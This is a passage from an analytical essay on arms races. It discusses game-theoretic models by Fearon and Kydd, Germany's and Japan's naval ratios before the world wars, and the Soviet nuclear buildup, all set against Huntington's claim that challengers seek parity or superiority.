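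Fearon finds that when one state is greedy and the other wants only security, the security seeker has at least as many weapons as its greedy rival if the race ends peacefully. The greedy state has no use for weapons if its rival is sure to match them, so it builds only when it hopes that the rival might not. The security seeker has to build, because it will lose everything if it guesses wrong.

Fearon calculates outcomes for five sets of assumptions, and under each, at least 97 per cent of races end peacefully, with the security seeker building once and the greedy state not building. Between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent end in war. But if both states build in the first round, the chance of war rises to between about 2.5 and 46 per cent. Making the greedy state less greedy can make war more likely, because the security seeker then takes more risks. A challenger that stops short of parity may therefore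 be an aggressor that the leader has deterred, so a small force is poor evidence of peaceful aims.

Suspicion can also lead peaceful states to parity, as in another variant where neither state knows whether the other is greedy. In one of Fearon's numerical examples, a round of arming costs half of what a state receives in a period, and states discount the future by 15 per cent per period. A security seeker will then build if it thinks the chance that its rival is greedy is above about 13 per cent. Two peaceful states that are this suspicious will both arm, end up level, and learn nothing about each other, since a greedy state would also have armed.

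States may also differ in how fast they can build. If both would like to expand, the faster builder's advantage may be large enough for it to attack immediately. In the worked example, it must build more than 1.86 times as fast as its rival to do so, or 1.36 times as fast if the model squares each side's forces. With a smaller advantage, both states build at first, and later each reaches a point where it can't be sure the other will continue. A slower builder can survive such a race with fewer weapons than its rival, but the danger of war comes late in the race. Fearon describes this part of the analysis as preliminary.

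The model leaves out the cost of maintaining weapons, which Fearon thinks would lengthen races and could make war more attractive as a way to escape the expense. It also leaves out third states and, in its main versions, negotiation.

### Arming for a better bargain

Many challengers want something more than safety but short of conquest, such as a colony, a border change or a say in other states' affairs, and they expect weapons to help them get it. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) models this case. Two states dispute something they can divide in any proportion. One makes an offer, both spend part of their income on arms, the first state makes another offer, and then either can attack. Because war is costly, there is always some division that both prefer to fighting.

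In Arlt's model, each state chooses among three levels of spending. It can spend little and concede part of what it has. It can spend just enough that its rival no longer has a credible threat to attack, which leaves the existing division in place. Or it can spend enough to make its own threat credible, so that the rival has to offer it more. Spending between the second and third levels is wasted because it adds neither safety nor leverage. Richer states are more likely to make demands, and poorer ones to concede.

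Suppose the challenger in the worked example starts with 0.3 of the prize and the leader with 0.7, and war still costs each side 0.15. The leader would gain from attacking only with more than an 85 per cent chance of winning, so the challenger is safe with about 18 per cent of the leader's force. The challenger would gain from attacking with any chance above 45 per cent, which takes about 82 per cent of the leader's force. At 70 per cent of the leader's force, the challenger is safe but has no credible threat, and it could have been just as safe with far fewer weapons. At parity, the leader should raise the challenger's share to at least 0.35 to avoid a war.

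A dissatisfied challenger can therefore have good reason to aim below parity, since it has less to lose from a war than the leader. This weakens Huntington's reasoning further. But only a narrow range of forces below parity produces concessions, and the gains are small. In this example, the challenger could insist on an equal share only once it had a 65 per cent chance of victory. Huntington's expectation that challengers will demand parity or more looks more plausible for states that want a large change.

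If both governments know everything relevant, they can foresee the outcome of a race and agree on it at once, so neither a race nor a war takes place. In Kydd's model, races occur when the leader does not know how much strain the challenger can bear. A poor challenger may demand as much as a rich one would, and the bluff works if the leader believes it. If the leader refuses, both arm, and the race shows whether the challenger is rich or poor. A rich challenger builds enough to get its revision, while a poor one builds only enough to defend what it already had. This could explain why a challenger might announce a grand target and settle for much less without having changed its mind.

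According to Kydd, arms races may make war less likely because they reduce uncertainty about relative power. Kydd also concludes that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed, in disputes where uncertainty could lead to war. These conclusions depend on arms races revealing relative power, which real ones may not do. The French and German general staffs were still misjudging each other's armies in 1914. Kydd's model also has only one round of arming, and the states are uncertain only about income.

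Kydd's earlier model, from 1997, shows how much depends on such choices. As Arlt describes it, two states want only security, but each fears that the other is greedy. Each arms in self-defence, sees the other arming, becomes more suspicious and attacks, partly because striking first is an advantage. In the 2000 model, no race ends in war. Arlt compares seven models of races and war, of which two lead to war, two to peace, and three to either.

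In one of those three, by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, two states choose among low, middle and high levels of arms without seeing each other's choice. A middle level is enough to deter a rival at the high level, and it costs less than matching it. But if both states always chose the middle level, one could save money by dropping to the low level, and the other would then be tempted to go high and attack. So no single level is stable, and each state varies its level unpredictably. The model's main weakness, which Arlt stresses, is its assumption that weapons last only one period.

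### When a fixed number is enough

Sufficiency is a sensible goal when a state can make war too damaging to be worthwhile for its rival, whatever the odds of victory. In the worked example with equal shares, an attacker certain to win would gain 0.5. If war does it at least that much damage, no advantage in numbers makes an attack worthwhile. Suppose each of the defender's weapons that gets through does the attacker 0.05 worth of damage. It is then enough for ten to get through, whether the attacker has a hundred weapons or ten thousand.

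Glaser makes the argument without numbers in GW Research (2012), a George Washington University magazine. He calls it a "grave mistake" to compare two states' resources without considering how easily each can defend itself. Distance helps, especially across water, and so do nuclear weapons, because the ability to retaliate can deter a much richer and more powerful adversary. Brito and Intriligator's 1984 model of a missile war expresses the threshold in casualties. As Arlt describes it, each state has a maximum number of deaths it will accept, and the sizes of the two arsenals determine whether either can attack without exceeding its limit. A race that takes both sides to levels at which neither can attack within its limit makes them safer, and disarmament can make war possible again.

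How many weapons are enough still depends partly on the rival. If the attacker can destroy 80 per cent of the defender's weapons before they are used, the defender needs fifty to be sure that ten survive. If that share rises to 90 per cent, the defender needs a hundred. It can respond by building more weapons or by making them harder to find, which is why nuclear powers put so much effort into second-strike forces. The defender can ignore increases in the rival's total as long as enough of its own weapons would survive. Otherwise, its supposedly absolute goal changes whenever the rival improves its weapons, and the race continues.

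A force large enough to deter an attack also meets only one of a challenger's possible needs. Ten weapons may stop a leader from attacking, but they do not let the challenger credibly threaten to attack the leader over a disputed border, because the leader could retaliate. A challenger that wants to change the status quo may keep building after it is safe from attack.

### Racing to develop a weapon

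All these models count weapons that both states already know how to build. In a qualitative race, states must first develop the weapon. Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) treats this as a contest in research spending, in which each state's effort depends on its position relative to the other. Later models of AI races often have a similar form.

A laggard may spend more or less than the leader, depending on whether finishing second is worth anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being first is worth 1, being second is worth nothing, and one more research project costs 0.05. When the rivals are level, the project might raise a state's chance of finishing first from 50 to 60 per cent, which is worth 0.10, so the state funds it. When the state is far behind, the same project might raise its chance only from 5 to 7 per cent. That is worth 0.02, less than the project costs,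 so the laggard cuts its spending. The leader can then spend less too, so such a race is most intense when the rivals are close.

Now suppose that a state without the weapon would be at its rival's mercy, so that having it, even second, is worth 0.6. A project that raises the laggard's chance of ever finishing from 40 to 60 per cent is then worth 0.12, and the laggard pays for it however far ahead the leader is. The laggard may even outspend a leader that has already finished. Its practical goal in such a race is parity, in the sense of having the weapon at all, and only a state that can hope to be first has reason to seek superiority.

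This kind of reasoning assumes that the states know roughly how far each has to go, which is often what they most want to find out. It also covers the race only until one state has a working weapon. How long that state stays ahead depends on how easily its rival can copy or steal the design, and on whether the leader attacks before the rival finishes.

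## Naval challengers that aimed below parity: Germany and Japan

The German and Japanese navies deliberately aimed for only part of their rival's strength, as we would expect some challengers to do if a weaker state can be safe with half or two-thirds of its rival's force. In 1900 the German navy office planned a battle fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's, and from 1907 the Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength. Planners in both countries expected better odds than these ratios suggest, because the stronger navy had commitments elsewhere and could not send all its ships.

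### Germany's plan for a two-thirds fleet

Germany had only a minor navy in the mid-1890s. Its attempts to gain influence in southern Africa had ended in a diplomatic defeat over the Kruger telegram. In that message, sent in January 1896, Kaiser Wilhelm II congratulated the Boer president Paul Kruger on repelling a British-led raid. In June 1897 Tirpitz, who was about to take charge of the navy office, called England Germany's most dangerous naval enemy and asked for enough ships to serve "as a political power factor". The Reichstag passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900.

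Historians still argue about what drove the plan. Some emphasise the Kaiser, who admired the Royal Navy and wanted to surpass it, and others stress Tirpitz's ambition for his own department. Followers of Eckart Kehr think the landed elite wanted a navy to win over the industrial middle class and patriotic workers. Matthew Seligmann, in the volume edited by Mahnken and colleagues, finds merit in all these explanations but thinks the hope of gaining peacetime leverage over other powers mattered most. A fleet meant for leverage did not have to be able to beat the Royal Navy.

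Tirpitz justified this hope militarily with his *risk theory*. As the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* explains, he wanted a battle fleet so strong that fighting it would endanger the world position of even the greatest sea power. Britain might win the war, but it would lose so many ships that France or Russia could then overpower it. To avoid that risk, Britain would come to terms with Germany.

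Germany planned a battle fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's, according to a February 1900 draft memo from the navy office's budget department, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900). The law of 1898 provided for a fleet one-third as strong, and a planned amendment would raise it to two-thirds. The officials ruled out a war on British merchant shipping because Britain had too great a lead in overseas bases and ships. They preferred to threaten the British home fleet because Britain had no army able to protect the country if it lost that fleet.

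The officials also explained why Britain could not simply build more ships. By 1920 it would have to replace old ships amounting to nearly three times the tonnage of the whole German fleet under the 1898 law, and it already struggled to recruit sailors. Germany would also keep two-thirds of its battle-fleet tonnage in service, twice the British proportion. If the British fleet is 100 and the German fleet 67, Germany would have about 44 in service and Britain 33. The officials wrote of German "supremacy" on this measure. They were therefore aiming for fewer ships than Britain in total but more ships ready to fight.

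Historians usually say Tirpitz aimed for two German ships for every three British, a ratio the military-history site Weapons and Warfare also gives, but they disagree about whether he privately wanted more. His plan for sixty battleships fits either view. Sixty would be two-thirds of a British fleet of ninety, but it would match the British fleet if Britain stayed at sixty, and his own officials were predicting that Britain could not keep pace. The papers of 1897 and 1900 do not settle the question, because two-thirds was enough for their argument and a department that hoped for parity would have had good reason not to write it down.

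Seligmann shows that the plan rested on several assumptions. Tirpitz assumed that Britain would always keep many battleships overseas to guard its empire. He thought that German battleships could do without long range and comfortable quarters because they had to fight only in the North Sea, and at first he accepted smaller ships with smaller guns. Because he built the fleet mainly for its political effect, he did not pay to keep it ready for battle all year. These savings would make German battleships cheaper than British ones, as long as the two navies competed only in numbers and designs kept changing as slowly as they had since 1894.

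### Why the risk theory failed

The theory depended on a third navy hostile to Britain, and Britain removed that threat by settling its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Huntington argues that the German build-up tended to drive Britain towards the powers that Tirpitz expected to attack it. Both countries' fleets had also weakened, as the French navy declined from about 1902 and Japan destroyed most of Russia's Pacific and Baltic fleets in 1904–05.

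Huntington adds that an inferior German fleet was unlikely to do serious damage to a superior British one "for technical reasons", which he does not explain. One likely reason is that a larger fleet fires more shells while the enemy's fire is spread over more targets. A common rule of thumb therefore compares the squares of the number of ships in each fleet. By this rule, if 100 British ships fought 67 equally good German ships to the finish, about 74 British ships would survive. Losing a quarter of the fleet would have been dangerous in 1900, because under the two-power standard the French and Russian fleets together might be as large as the British. Such a loss would have been much less dangerous once neither France nor Russia was likely to attack.

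Contrary to what Tirpitz had assumed, Britain also scaled down its presence in American and East Asian waters, and after 1912 it kept still more ships fully crewed at home. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became the navy's professional head in 1904, made "Absolute Instant Readiness for War" the aim of his reforms.

The German fleet was much less ready than the officials of 1900 had promised. Its conscripts served for only three years, and each October new recruits replaced men who had just learned their work. A British naval attaché reported that many German officers admitted their ships were not truly fit to fight from October to February. The fleet's leaders complained that it was ready for war only four months a year.

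This weakness made the years of building more dangerous. Tirpitz already feared a British attack in this period, which he called the "danger zone". Some people in high British circles talked of "Copenhagening" the German fleet, a reference to the Royal Navy's seizure of the Danish fleet in 1807. The British government never seriously considered this, but German leaders had periodic scares. Arthur Lee, a civilian minister at the Admiralty, added to their fears by boasting that in a war Britain would strike before the other side had read of the declaration of war in the newspapers.

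### How the Dreadnought reopened the race

HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, was faster and more heavily armed than any earlier battleship and made them all obsolescent. Britain had 63 of these older battleships to Germany's 26, which gave Germany 41 per cent of British strength. In the new type, Britain had authorised twelve ships by 1908 and Germany nine, or 75 per cent. Weapons and Warfare counts ten German ships, or 83 per cent. In Huntington's account, the new ship allowed Germany to aim for possible parity instead of a risk fleet, which Britain's agreement with France had already made meaningless.

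Fisher had good reasons to go first. Several navies had been considering a battleship with only heavy guns since 1903, the United States authorised two comparable ships in March 1905, and Germany was moving the same way. British yards also built faster than any others, so Fisher favoured what he called "plunging", which meant waiting until a rival had committed itself to a design and then producing a much better one. Each class of British battleship after the *Dreadnought* was larger than the last, and by the *Queen Elizabeth* class, eight years later, displacement had grown by almost 80 per cent.

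Plunging strained Germany's finances more than Britain's. The *Dreadnought* cost £1.78 million and the *Queen Elizabeth* £3.01 million, while the price of a German battleship rose from 24 million marks before the *Dreadnought* to 45 million by the start of the war. Germany also had to dredge its harbours and widen the Kiel Canal between the Baltic and the North Sea. Its naval budget rose by 105 per cent between 1905 and 1914, from 233 million to 479 million marks, while British naval estimates, after an early fall, were 32 per cent higher in 1913–14 than in 1904–05. Britain could also pay more easily because its 1909 budget had broadened its taxes, while Germany lacked the tax base to sustain such increases. In 1908 Tirpitz asked through a private channel whether Britain would agree to limit the size of ships and guns, and Fisher refused.

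Germany's fleet of Dreadnought-type battleships and battle cruisers (faster ships with similar guns) peaked at 64 per cent of Britain's in 1911. It never reached the 75 per cent that the authorisations of 1908 had seemed to promise, partly because of the British scare of 1909, which rested on an unfounded suspicion. A German law of 1908 had sped up building, while Parliament had approved only two capital ships for 1908–09. Britain responded with the four "contingency" ships. These raise the British count from twelve to sixteen, against nine German ships, and lower the German figure from 75 to 56 per cent.

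Ship counts also overstated Germany's strength. In June 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, compared fourteen new British battleships with the four that Germany was due to receive. The British ships could fire 215,000 pounds of shell in one broadside. The German ships could fire 55,120 pounds, or 26 per cent as much, mostly because there were fewer of them. Admiral Sir John Jellicoe compared the two fleets by displacement instead and warned that it was "highly dangerous" to assume that British ships were superior, or even equal. Churchill was not persuaded, and most of the Admiralty shared his confidence.

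Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) describes a small group of "revisionist" historians who argue that German expansion did not spur the Royal Navy into determined counter-action, and defends the older view that it did. The revisionists have a point about the *Dreadnought*, since Fisher had recommended continual improvement in ship design as early as 1883, long before Germany was a rival. But it is hard to explain the four extra ships of 1909 without Germany, or Churchill's decision in 1912 to drop plans for a smaller naval budget when details of a new German navy law reached London.

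### How the race ended

The German navy law of 1912 followed the Second Moroccan Crisis of 1911, when Britain backed France in a colonial dispute with Germany. The crisis made the German fleet's poor readiness seem alarming. The law added a few battleships, as Tirpitz wanted, but its main purpose was to satisfy the fleet's commanders with 15,000 more officers and men. Churchill told the Cabinet that Britain would have to prepare against 25 German battleships in active service instead of 17, and that about four-fifths of the German navy would be permanently on a war footing. But the German navy couldn't find enough engineers and other specialists to crew the ships, and Churchill was able to scale back the planned British response in the estimates for 1914–15.

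The crisis also drew the German government's attention to the army. In the winter of 1911–12 it reordered its priorities and gave the army its first substantial increase in manpower in two decades. The number of capital ships that Germany laid down each year fell from four to two. Tirpitz hoped to bring forward another navy law in 1913, but the chancellor and the treasury stopped him. Britain consistently authorised twice as many new ships as Germany during this period.

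Britain and Germany never signed an agreement. Between 1912 and 1914 Churchill repeatedly proposed a pause in shipbuilding, but it would have frozen Britain's lead, and Germany saw no benefit in it. Relations improved anyway, and Tirpitz accepted the 16:10 ratio. Germany finished with about ten ships for every sixteen British ones, roughly one fewer than under the two-thirds ratio its navy office had proposed in 1900. It had nearly reached its numerical goal but gained almost none of the political influence that the fleet was meant to bring.

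Germans close to the policy recognised this. Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the chancellor, wrote in 1914 that the English would always be able to build twice as much. In May that year Capelle, by then Tirpitz's deputy, admitted in a note he drafted for an audience with the Kaiser that British growth endangered the whole foundation of German fleet policy.

Seligmann argues that this defeat made Germany more willing to fight. While the plan still seemed likely to work, Tirpitz opposed risky foreign policy because he needed two decades of peace. By October 1913 he was arguing that it was more honourable for Germany to risk defeat in a war for its greatest ambitions than to give them up meekly. The widened Kiel Canal would be ready in the summer of 1914, and the gap between the two fleets would be smallest towards the end of that year. This is good evidence that Tirpitz had changed his mind, but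 weaker evidence that the navy helped to bring on war, because by 1914 the land race dominated European military policy and the army had more influence on the government than the navy did.

### Japan's 70 per cent

Japan adopted its ratio in the Imperial Defence Plan of 1907, two years after it defeated Russia. According to Nish's review of Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor*, the plan treated the United States as the navy's "hypothetical enemy", called for 70 per cent of American strength and argued for an "eight-eight" fleet. This meant eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). To keep sixteen ships that young, Japan would have to build two a year indefinitely.

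An article on Weapons and Warfare traces the figure to the strategist Sato Tetsutaro and his colleagues at the Naval Staff College in Tokyo. They concluded that sixteen capital ships would give Japan 70 per cent of any attacking fleet, the margin it needed for victory. Sixteen is 70 per cent of about 23, so sixteen ships would be enough only while no attacker could send more than about 23. The American programme of 1916, which aimed at a navy "second to none", threatened to let the United States send more.

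The reasoning was partly geographical. Before the Panama Canal opened in 1914, Japanese planners expected the United States to keep half its fleet in the Atlantic. A Japanese fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one would then outnumber the American ships in the Pacific by seven to five, and even a 60 per cent fleet would outnumber them by six to five. Once American ships could pass quickly through the canal, Japan had to prepare to meet the whole fleet and needed some other way to make up for its smaller numbers.

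The Japanese navy planned to wear the enemy down before the main battle. Akiyama Saneyuki, who taught with Sato at the college, had developed a strategy of weakening a fleet with repeated attacks as it approached Japan. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* describes the seven-stage plan he drew up against the Russian fleet in 1905. It began with torpedo attacks south of the Tsushima Straits, followed by a general fleet action, night attacks and finally mines outside Vladivostok. The plan became the Japanese navy's model for later wars.

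The ratio determines how much of this work the smaller units have to do. If 100 American ships set out and Japan has 70, Japan must sink or disable 30 to fight the main battle on equal terms. With 60 it must sink or disable 40, a third more. The battle of Tsushima gave little reason to think this was possible. The Russians entered the straits undetected, so the early torpedo attacks never took place, and the Japanese battle fleet won the main action without them. The Russians had also sailed halfway round the world to get there.

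American planning seemed to confirm Japan's figure of 70 per cent. The Japanese naval staff gathered from intelligence reports, including a copy of a confidential war plan obtained in October 1920, that the US Navy wanted at least three ships to Japan's two before it crossed the Pacific to cut off Japan's trade. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the United States would have 1.43 ships for each Japanese ship, just short of the 1.5 it wanted. At 60 per cent it would have 1.67, more than enough. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation to the Washington Conference of 1921–22, concluded that the two navies had worked from the same premises, and that this was why the United States insisted on 60 per cent and Japan on 70.

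This explains why Japanese officers regarded 60 per cent as unsafe and 70 per cent as tolerable, but the calculation is less precise than it looks. If the chance of victory depends on the squares of the two fleets' numbers, as in the rule for gunnery battles, 100 American ships have a 67 per cent chance of beating 70 Japanese ships and a 74 per cent chance of beating 60. The chance rises gradually, with no jump at 67 Japanese ships, where the American lead reaches three to two. That ratio mattered largely because American planners were believed to treat it as a condition for attacking.

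Kato Kanji also argued that the United States could turn its industry into warships once a war began, so Japan had to win early with the fleet it already had. Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, the head of the delegation, concluded from the same industrial strength that Japan could not afford to race at all. He also considered American bases in the Philippines and Guam more important than a few points in the ratio, since without them the American fleet would struggle to fight so far from home. At Washington he accepted 60 per cent in return for a freeze on fortifying those islands.

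The Washington Naval Treaty left Japan with ten capital ships to America's eighteen, about 60 per cent by tonnage, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. At 70 per cent of the American number, Japan would have had twelve or thirteen. Many officers never accepted this difference of two or three ships. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) describes how the navy's 1934 demand for a drastic revision of the treaty system led Japan to leave it two years later.

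### What the two cases do to the "parity or superiority" rule

If Japan's contest with the United States between 1916 and 1922 is an exception, as Germany's race was, Huntington's rule could still hold in eleven of his thirteen races, or 85 per cent. But even counting Japan's target of 70 per cent, the challenger's target is known in only five races, and in three of those the challenger wanted parity or better. Five races are too few to establish a new rule, but three in five is much weaker support than "nine out of ten".

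Whether Japan was a challenger is open to argument. It chose its 70 per cent ratio in 1907, nine years before the American programme that began the race on Huntington's list. By 1916 Japan was the strongest naval power in its own waters, so we could reasonably treat the United States as the challenger there and Japan's ratio as an attempt to keep its lead.

Japan's case also shows why a slogan is poor evidence of a goal. Kato Kanji held that Japan was entitled to full equality as a sovereign state and that 70 per cent was already a concession. To prepare for the next naval conference, a navy committee recommended demanding parity at first and being ready to compromise. A historian who knew only of the opening demand would have counted Japan as evidence for Huntington's view.

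Both navies did plan to be superior at the place and time of battle. Germany expected to have more tonnage in service than Britain, and Japan expected to outnumber whatever part of the American fleet reached it first. A defender of the rule could count these plans as support for it, but that would make the rule almost impossible to refute, because nearly any state that prepares for war hopes to be stronger somewhere. It would also remove the rule's practical use, because a leader who wants to know how many ships a rival will build needs the ratio of total forces, which was below parity in both cases.

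Huntington replied that partial goals fail, as Germany's did. But a larger target probably would not have helped Germany. Trying for parity would have alarmed Britain sooner and cost more, and Britain had already won a race in numbers against France and Russia together. A different kind of navy might have served Germany better. Rear Admiral Sir Edmond Slade, a former head of British naval intelligence, was not worried by the German battle fleet but feared that armed merchant ships could paralyse British trade. The German officials had dismissed a strategy of attacking trade in 1900.

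Japan's experience counts against Huntington's conclusion more directly. In the same essay he writes that Japan attacked in 1941 partly to forestall the "inevitable loss" of its naval superiority in the western Pacific, which the American two-ocean building programme was about to bring. So Japan's navy, though long smaller than the American navy overall, was still stronger in the region Japan cared about, because the United States was far away and had not yet chosen to build as much as it could. Germany had neither advantage, because Britain's home fleet was just across the North Sea and Britain was willing to outbuild it.

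## Nuclear challengers: the Soviet Union and China

Germany and Japan aimed for a set ratio to their rivals' fleets because a navy's safety depended on how many enemy ships could reach the battle. Nuclear weapons ought to make such ratios unnecessary, because a state that can still destroy its attacker's cities after an attack does not have to win a battle. It could build a fixed number of weapons and stop. China did roughly that in the 1980s, but its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. The Soviet Union passed the number it needed for retaliation in the 1960s and kept building until its strategic forces, the weapons able to reach the rival's homeland, roughly equalled the American ones.

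### From the first bomb to rough parity

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but for years it had few ways to deliver one to an American city. In the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would deploy intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) faster than they could, but the gap never appeared. According to the strategist Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to make the world think he had more ICBMs than he did. Meanwhile the Soviet Union was deploying far more medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, than Washington had expected.

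The large increase in ICBMs came later. In the table, the figures for the 1960s are Wohlstetter's. The rest come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who oversaw the defence industry. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) was among the first studies to use these papers, and it lists the missiles by type. The totals in the last column come from multiplying the number of missiles of each type by the number of warheads each carried, then adding the results.

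| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers | Warheads on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | about 200 | one each |
| Mid-1967 | about 570 | one each |
| 1970 | 1,254 | 1,254 |
| 1976 | 1,416 | about 3,160 |
| 1985 | 1,397 | about 6,450 |
| 1990 | 1,398 | about 6,460 |

Between 1970 and 1985 the number of launchers grew by only 11 per cent, while the number of warheads grew fivefold. Most of the difference came from MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile attack several targets. The United States finished putting them on its ICBMs in the mid-1970s, when it had about 2,200 ICBM warheads. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. The 1972 SALT arms agreement did not restrict MIRVs, and its 1979 successor restricted them only moderately.

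"Rough parity" is a fair description of the strategic balance as a whole, but each side was behind in some categories. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union led in ICBM warheads and in throw-weight, the total load its missiles could carry. The United States still had more strategic warheads overall, and more of its forces were likely to survive an attack, partly because it relied less on missiles in fixed silos.

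### Did Moscow want superiority?

In 1976 a panel known as Team B reviewed American intelligence on Soviet forces. Its members thought the intelligence agencies had been too relaxed. The historian Richard Pipes, who led the panel, published the essay "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" the next year. Official estimates soon also attributed to Moscow the goal to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

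The case that the Soviet Union wanted more than deterrence rested largely on the size and steadiness of its build-up, since it kept adding warheads after reaching equality. Many Americans also feared a "window of vulnerability". On a common estimate, about 210 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs would soon be able to destroy 90 per cent of the American ones. An American president would then have only bombers and submarine missiles, which were too inaccurate to hit Soviet silos. Firing them at Soviet cities would invite the Soviet Union to destroy American cities with its remaining missiles, so the president might give in.

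Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and Soviet specialist, criticised this way of reasoning in a 1978 article on "imputing" intentions. A large arsenal doesn't reveal its owner's purpose, because a government needs many warheads whether it wants to destroy its rival's missiles or expects to lose most of its own in a surprise attack. Accuracy helps to distinguish the two, because a missile must be accurate to destroy a hardened silo but not to destroy a city.

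Podvig's documents contradict the American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. American analysts believed that half the warheads from the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, but Soviet flight tests put the distance at 350 to 400 metres. The difference matters because the usual formula for a silo's chance of survival depends on the square of that distance. If two warheads accurate to 250 metres had an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the same warheads accurate to 375 metres would have a 51 per cent chance. Podvig's own calculation, which uses the actual mix of missiles, suggests that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

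Podvig's account of Soviet decisions suggests that the Soviet Union was not simply trying and failing to get such a capability. In the late 1960s Soviet leaders, generals and designers argued so fiercely over strategy that participants called it the "small civil war". One option was to keep the missiles of the 1960s, which would have been useful only in a first strike because their silos were so weak. The leadership chose stronger silos and multiple warheads, so that more warheads would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. It then funded work to protect missile electronics from radiation, develop missiles that could move by road or rail, and build radars and satellites to warn of an attack. In the late 1970s it also considered accurate guided warheads, the most useful weapons for destroying silos, but did not deploy them.

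Some of this evidence is ambiguous, because a state that meant to fight and win a nuclear war would also want strong silos and reliable communications. The decision on guided warheads and the condition of the silos are harder to reconcile with that aim. In 1979 about 40 per cent of the silos were still weak, and only about 300 of the 1,400 ICBMs were likely to survive an American first strike. American intelligence had estimated that about 650 would survive.

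Former Soviet officials gave a similar account in interviews for a Pentagon study in the early 1990s. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the Soviet high command saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos were poorly protected and close together. It concluded that the Americans meant to strike first, because missiles in such silos would not survive a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union's own silos at the time would have supported the same conclusion about Soviet intentions.

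The interviews also suggest that Soviet leaders wanted more than survival. They did not want American leaders to feel secure enough to "try to exercise their will in Europe with impunity". A force that could only just retaliate might not have served this political aim. Podvig likewise allows that the Soviet Union may have sought advantage, "or at least parity".

The best-supported reading is that Moscow wanted insurance against a first strike and equal standing with the United States, while its weapons industry pushed the numbers up. The government chose three new MIRVed missiles instead of one largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. But plans from around 1970 called for the buildup to stop at 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s. The force had about 6,450 in 1985 and about 6,460 in 1990, so the Soviet Union more or less carried out its plan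 even though American policy changed several times in between. If it had been trying to outbuild the United States, it would probably have revised the figure.

### American forecasts of Soviet missiles

Wohlstetter tested a common belief of the early 1970s that the United States drove the arms race by always overestimating Soviet plans. He compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the annual statements of American defence secretaries between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviet Union actually deployed. The bottom of the predicted range was never too high, the middle was too high twice, and even the top reached the true number only nine times.

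On average, the middle of the predicted range was 67 per cent of the true number for ICBMs and 74 per cent for submarine-launched missiles. These figures understate the errors, because they include missiles that the Soviet Union had already built or begun when the forecasters wrote. Counting only new construction, the number of Soviet ICBMs grew three times as much as predicted. The 51 predictions aren't independent, since many of them concern the same missiles in successive years, but the forecasters were still predicting too few missiles at the end of the decade.

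Wohlstetter thought that Americans had projected their own strategic ideas onto the Soviet Union. A 1958 study by the National Planning Association had judged that 200 warheads could destroy a large country's main population centres. The Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs in 1964–65, and in 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, saw no sign that it wanted a force as large as America's. McNamara had inferred the Soviet goal from what he thought a sensible government would need. But the Soviet missiles were in weak silos, so fewer than 200 warheads would have survived an attack.

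After underestimating the Soviet Union while it was catching up, American intelligence overestimated it as it approached its planned limit. In 1974 the agencies predicted between 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, and in 1981–82 they still expected about 10,000 by 1988. The true figure was under 6,500. The agencies had assumed that two decades of steady growth would continue. Wohlstetter had warned in his article against swinging "from understatement to the opposite extreme" two years before Team B reported.

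### Does parity matter once both sides can retaliate?

According to the theory of *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), once each side has enough weapons that can survive an attack, neither can win a nuclear war, so extra weapons bring neither safety nor bargaining power. The theory implies that the Soviet Union wasted money on its last several thousand warheads, and that the United States could safely have ignored them.

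In the 1970s, when both sides had huge arsenals, the United States did not behave as though it believed in mutual assured destruction (MAD). Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* describes how Washington invested in missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos and periodically tried to develop defences for its population. Its planners prepared for a long nuclear war, with communications and surveillance that would let commanders choose new targets as it went on. A decade of SALT negotiations produced a treaty limiting missile defences, but otherwise little more than high ceilings on offensive weapons. If MAD were a good description of how governments think, an agreement to stop the arms race should have been easy, because neither side would have had anything to lose.

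MAD's supporters usually reply that domestic politics overrode the national interest, with presidents who knew better giving in to military services and hawkish politicians who wanted the weapons. Green thinks this explanation came after the fact and that few scholars tested it properly. He argues that the nuclear balance was "delicate". The stalemate depended on technology that might change and perceptions that might be wrong, so a government could reasonably compete to protect or improve its position. How hard it competed would depend on how well it thought its political system could sustain a race compared with its rival's.

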